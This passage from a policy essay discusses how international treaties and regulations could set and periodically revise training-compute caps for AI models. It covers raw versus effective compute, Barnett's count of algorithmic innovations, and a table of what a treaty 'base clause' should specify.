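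OpenAI dropped the number when it rewrote the framework in April 2025. The new version lists which releases need evaluation, including every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally.

### Draft treaties

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets a cap of 10^24 FLOP. A technical body set up by the treaty could revise the cap, with oversight from member governments. The draft doesn't tie revisions to a reference recipe or a particular test.

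That leaves governments free to argue for whichever estimate of progress suits them. A government that wanted a loose cap could cite Whitfill's correction of 1.13× a year, and one that wanted a strict cap could cite Epoch AI's guess of 10× a year. After three years, their proposed caps would differ by a factor of about 690.

The treaty's cap is based on mid-2025 methods, which serve as an implicit base. DeepSeek-V3 would be a natural starting point for an explicit base. DeepSeek has published much of the recipe but not the training corpus, so the parties would need a substitute corpus. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model trained with 10^24 FLOP needs about 1.8 trillion tokens, or roughly half of the public corpus DCLM-Baseline.

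### Raw compute or adjusted compute

Heim and Koessler recommend keeping raw training compute as the legal trigger. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and cloud providers can confirm it without learning how a developer trains its models. Publishing effective compute alongside actual compute would reveal how efficient a company's secret methods are. In Heim and Koessler's rough ranking of possible metrics, effective compute tracks risk better than raw compute and needs updating less often, but it is harder to measure and easier to game.

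Some people think a standard measure could one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. The comparison also shows why choosing a base is difficult, since measured GDP growth depended heavily on the base year until statisticians adopted chained indices.

Heim and Koessler's recommendation concerns filters rather than caps. Regulators may fail to examine a dangerous model if a filter is too high, whereas a cap that is too high may let developers legally build one. Heim and Koessler also think compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must take, although they accept precautionary measures that regulators can later remove.

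They suggest reviewing thresholds at least every couple of months, and mention the alternative of a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Such a threshold needs no base recipe and could work as a filter, but it is a poor way to recalibrate a cap because it would not hold capability constant.

The case for adjustment is that methods would probably keep improving under a cap. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used to pretrain two leading families of open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A quarter of them took negligible compute to develop. Researchers could have developed about half of the 36 even with their experiments capped at the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

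This doesn't show how fast efficiency would improve, because Barnett counts innovations without measuring how much each one helps. Published experiments also leave out failed attempts. Among innovations that did need significant compute, the amount needed was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend a typical one would need 10^24 FLOP by 2028. A strict cap might therefore slow progress more in future than it would have in the past. But Barnett notes that researchers with less compute would probably run smaller experiments and look for methods that suit them.

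Both arguments can be right if a treaty sets its cap in FLOP and uses effective compute only to revise that cap. The treaty would then need a clause that defines the base.

### What a base clause would need

None of these rules and policies contains a complete base clause. The following list is inferred from what they leave out and the errors those gaps would allow.

| Element | What the clause should specify |
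|---|---|
| Recipe | The architecture, the optimiser and the split between model size and data, with working code |
| Corpus | An archived collection of text large enough for a training run at the cap |
| Tokeniser | A fixed tokeniser, with losses converted to a figure per character |
| Test set | Held-out text of several kinds, the weight of each kind, and a way to replace the text if it leaks |
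| Evaluation scale | Several compute budgets up to the cap, with efficiency gains measured at equal performance |
| Tuning rule | The best standard that developers can reach when the parties sign, with no retuning afterwards |
| Rebasing date | A fixed date, early enough that the agency can still afford to train both recipes |
| Link method | A conversion that matches losses across a range of budgets, with the data published |

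The clause should also record the base's loss at the cap. The agency could keep the test text secret to prevent gaming, and publish a digital fingerprint of it so that outsiders could later verify that nobody had changed the text.

The parties also need to decide who must act and by when. The European Commission can amend its threshold to account for algorithmic improvements, but Article 51 sets no deadline for doing so. A treaty could avoid delay by requiring the agency to publish a new calculation every year, even if the cap stays the same.
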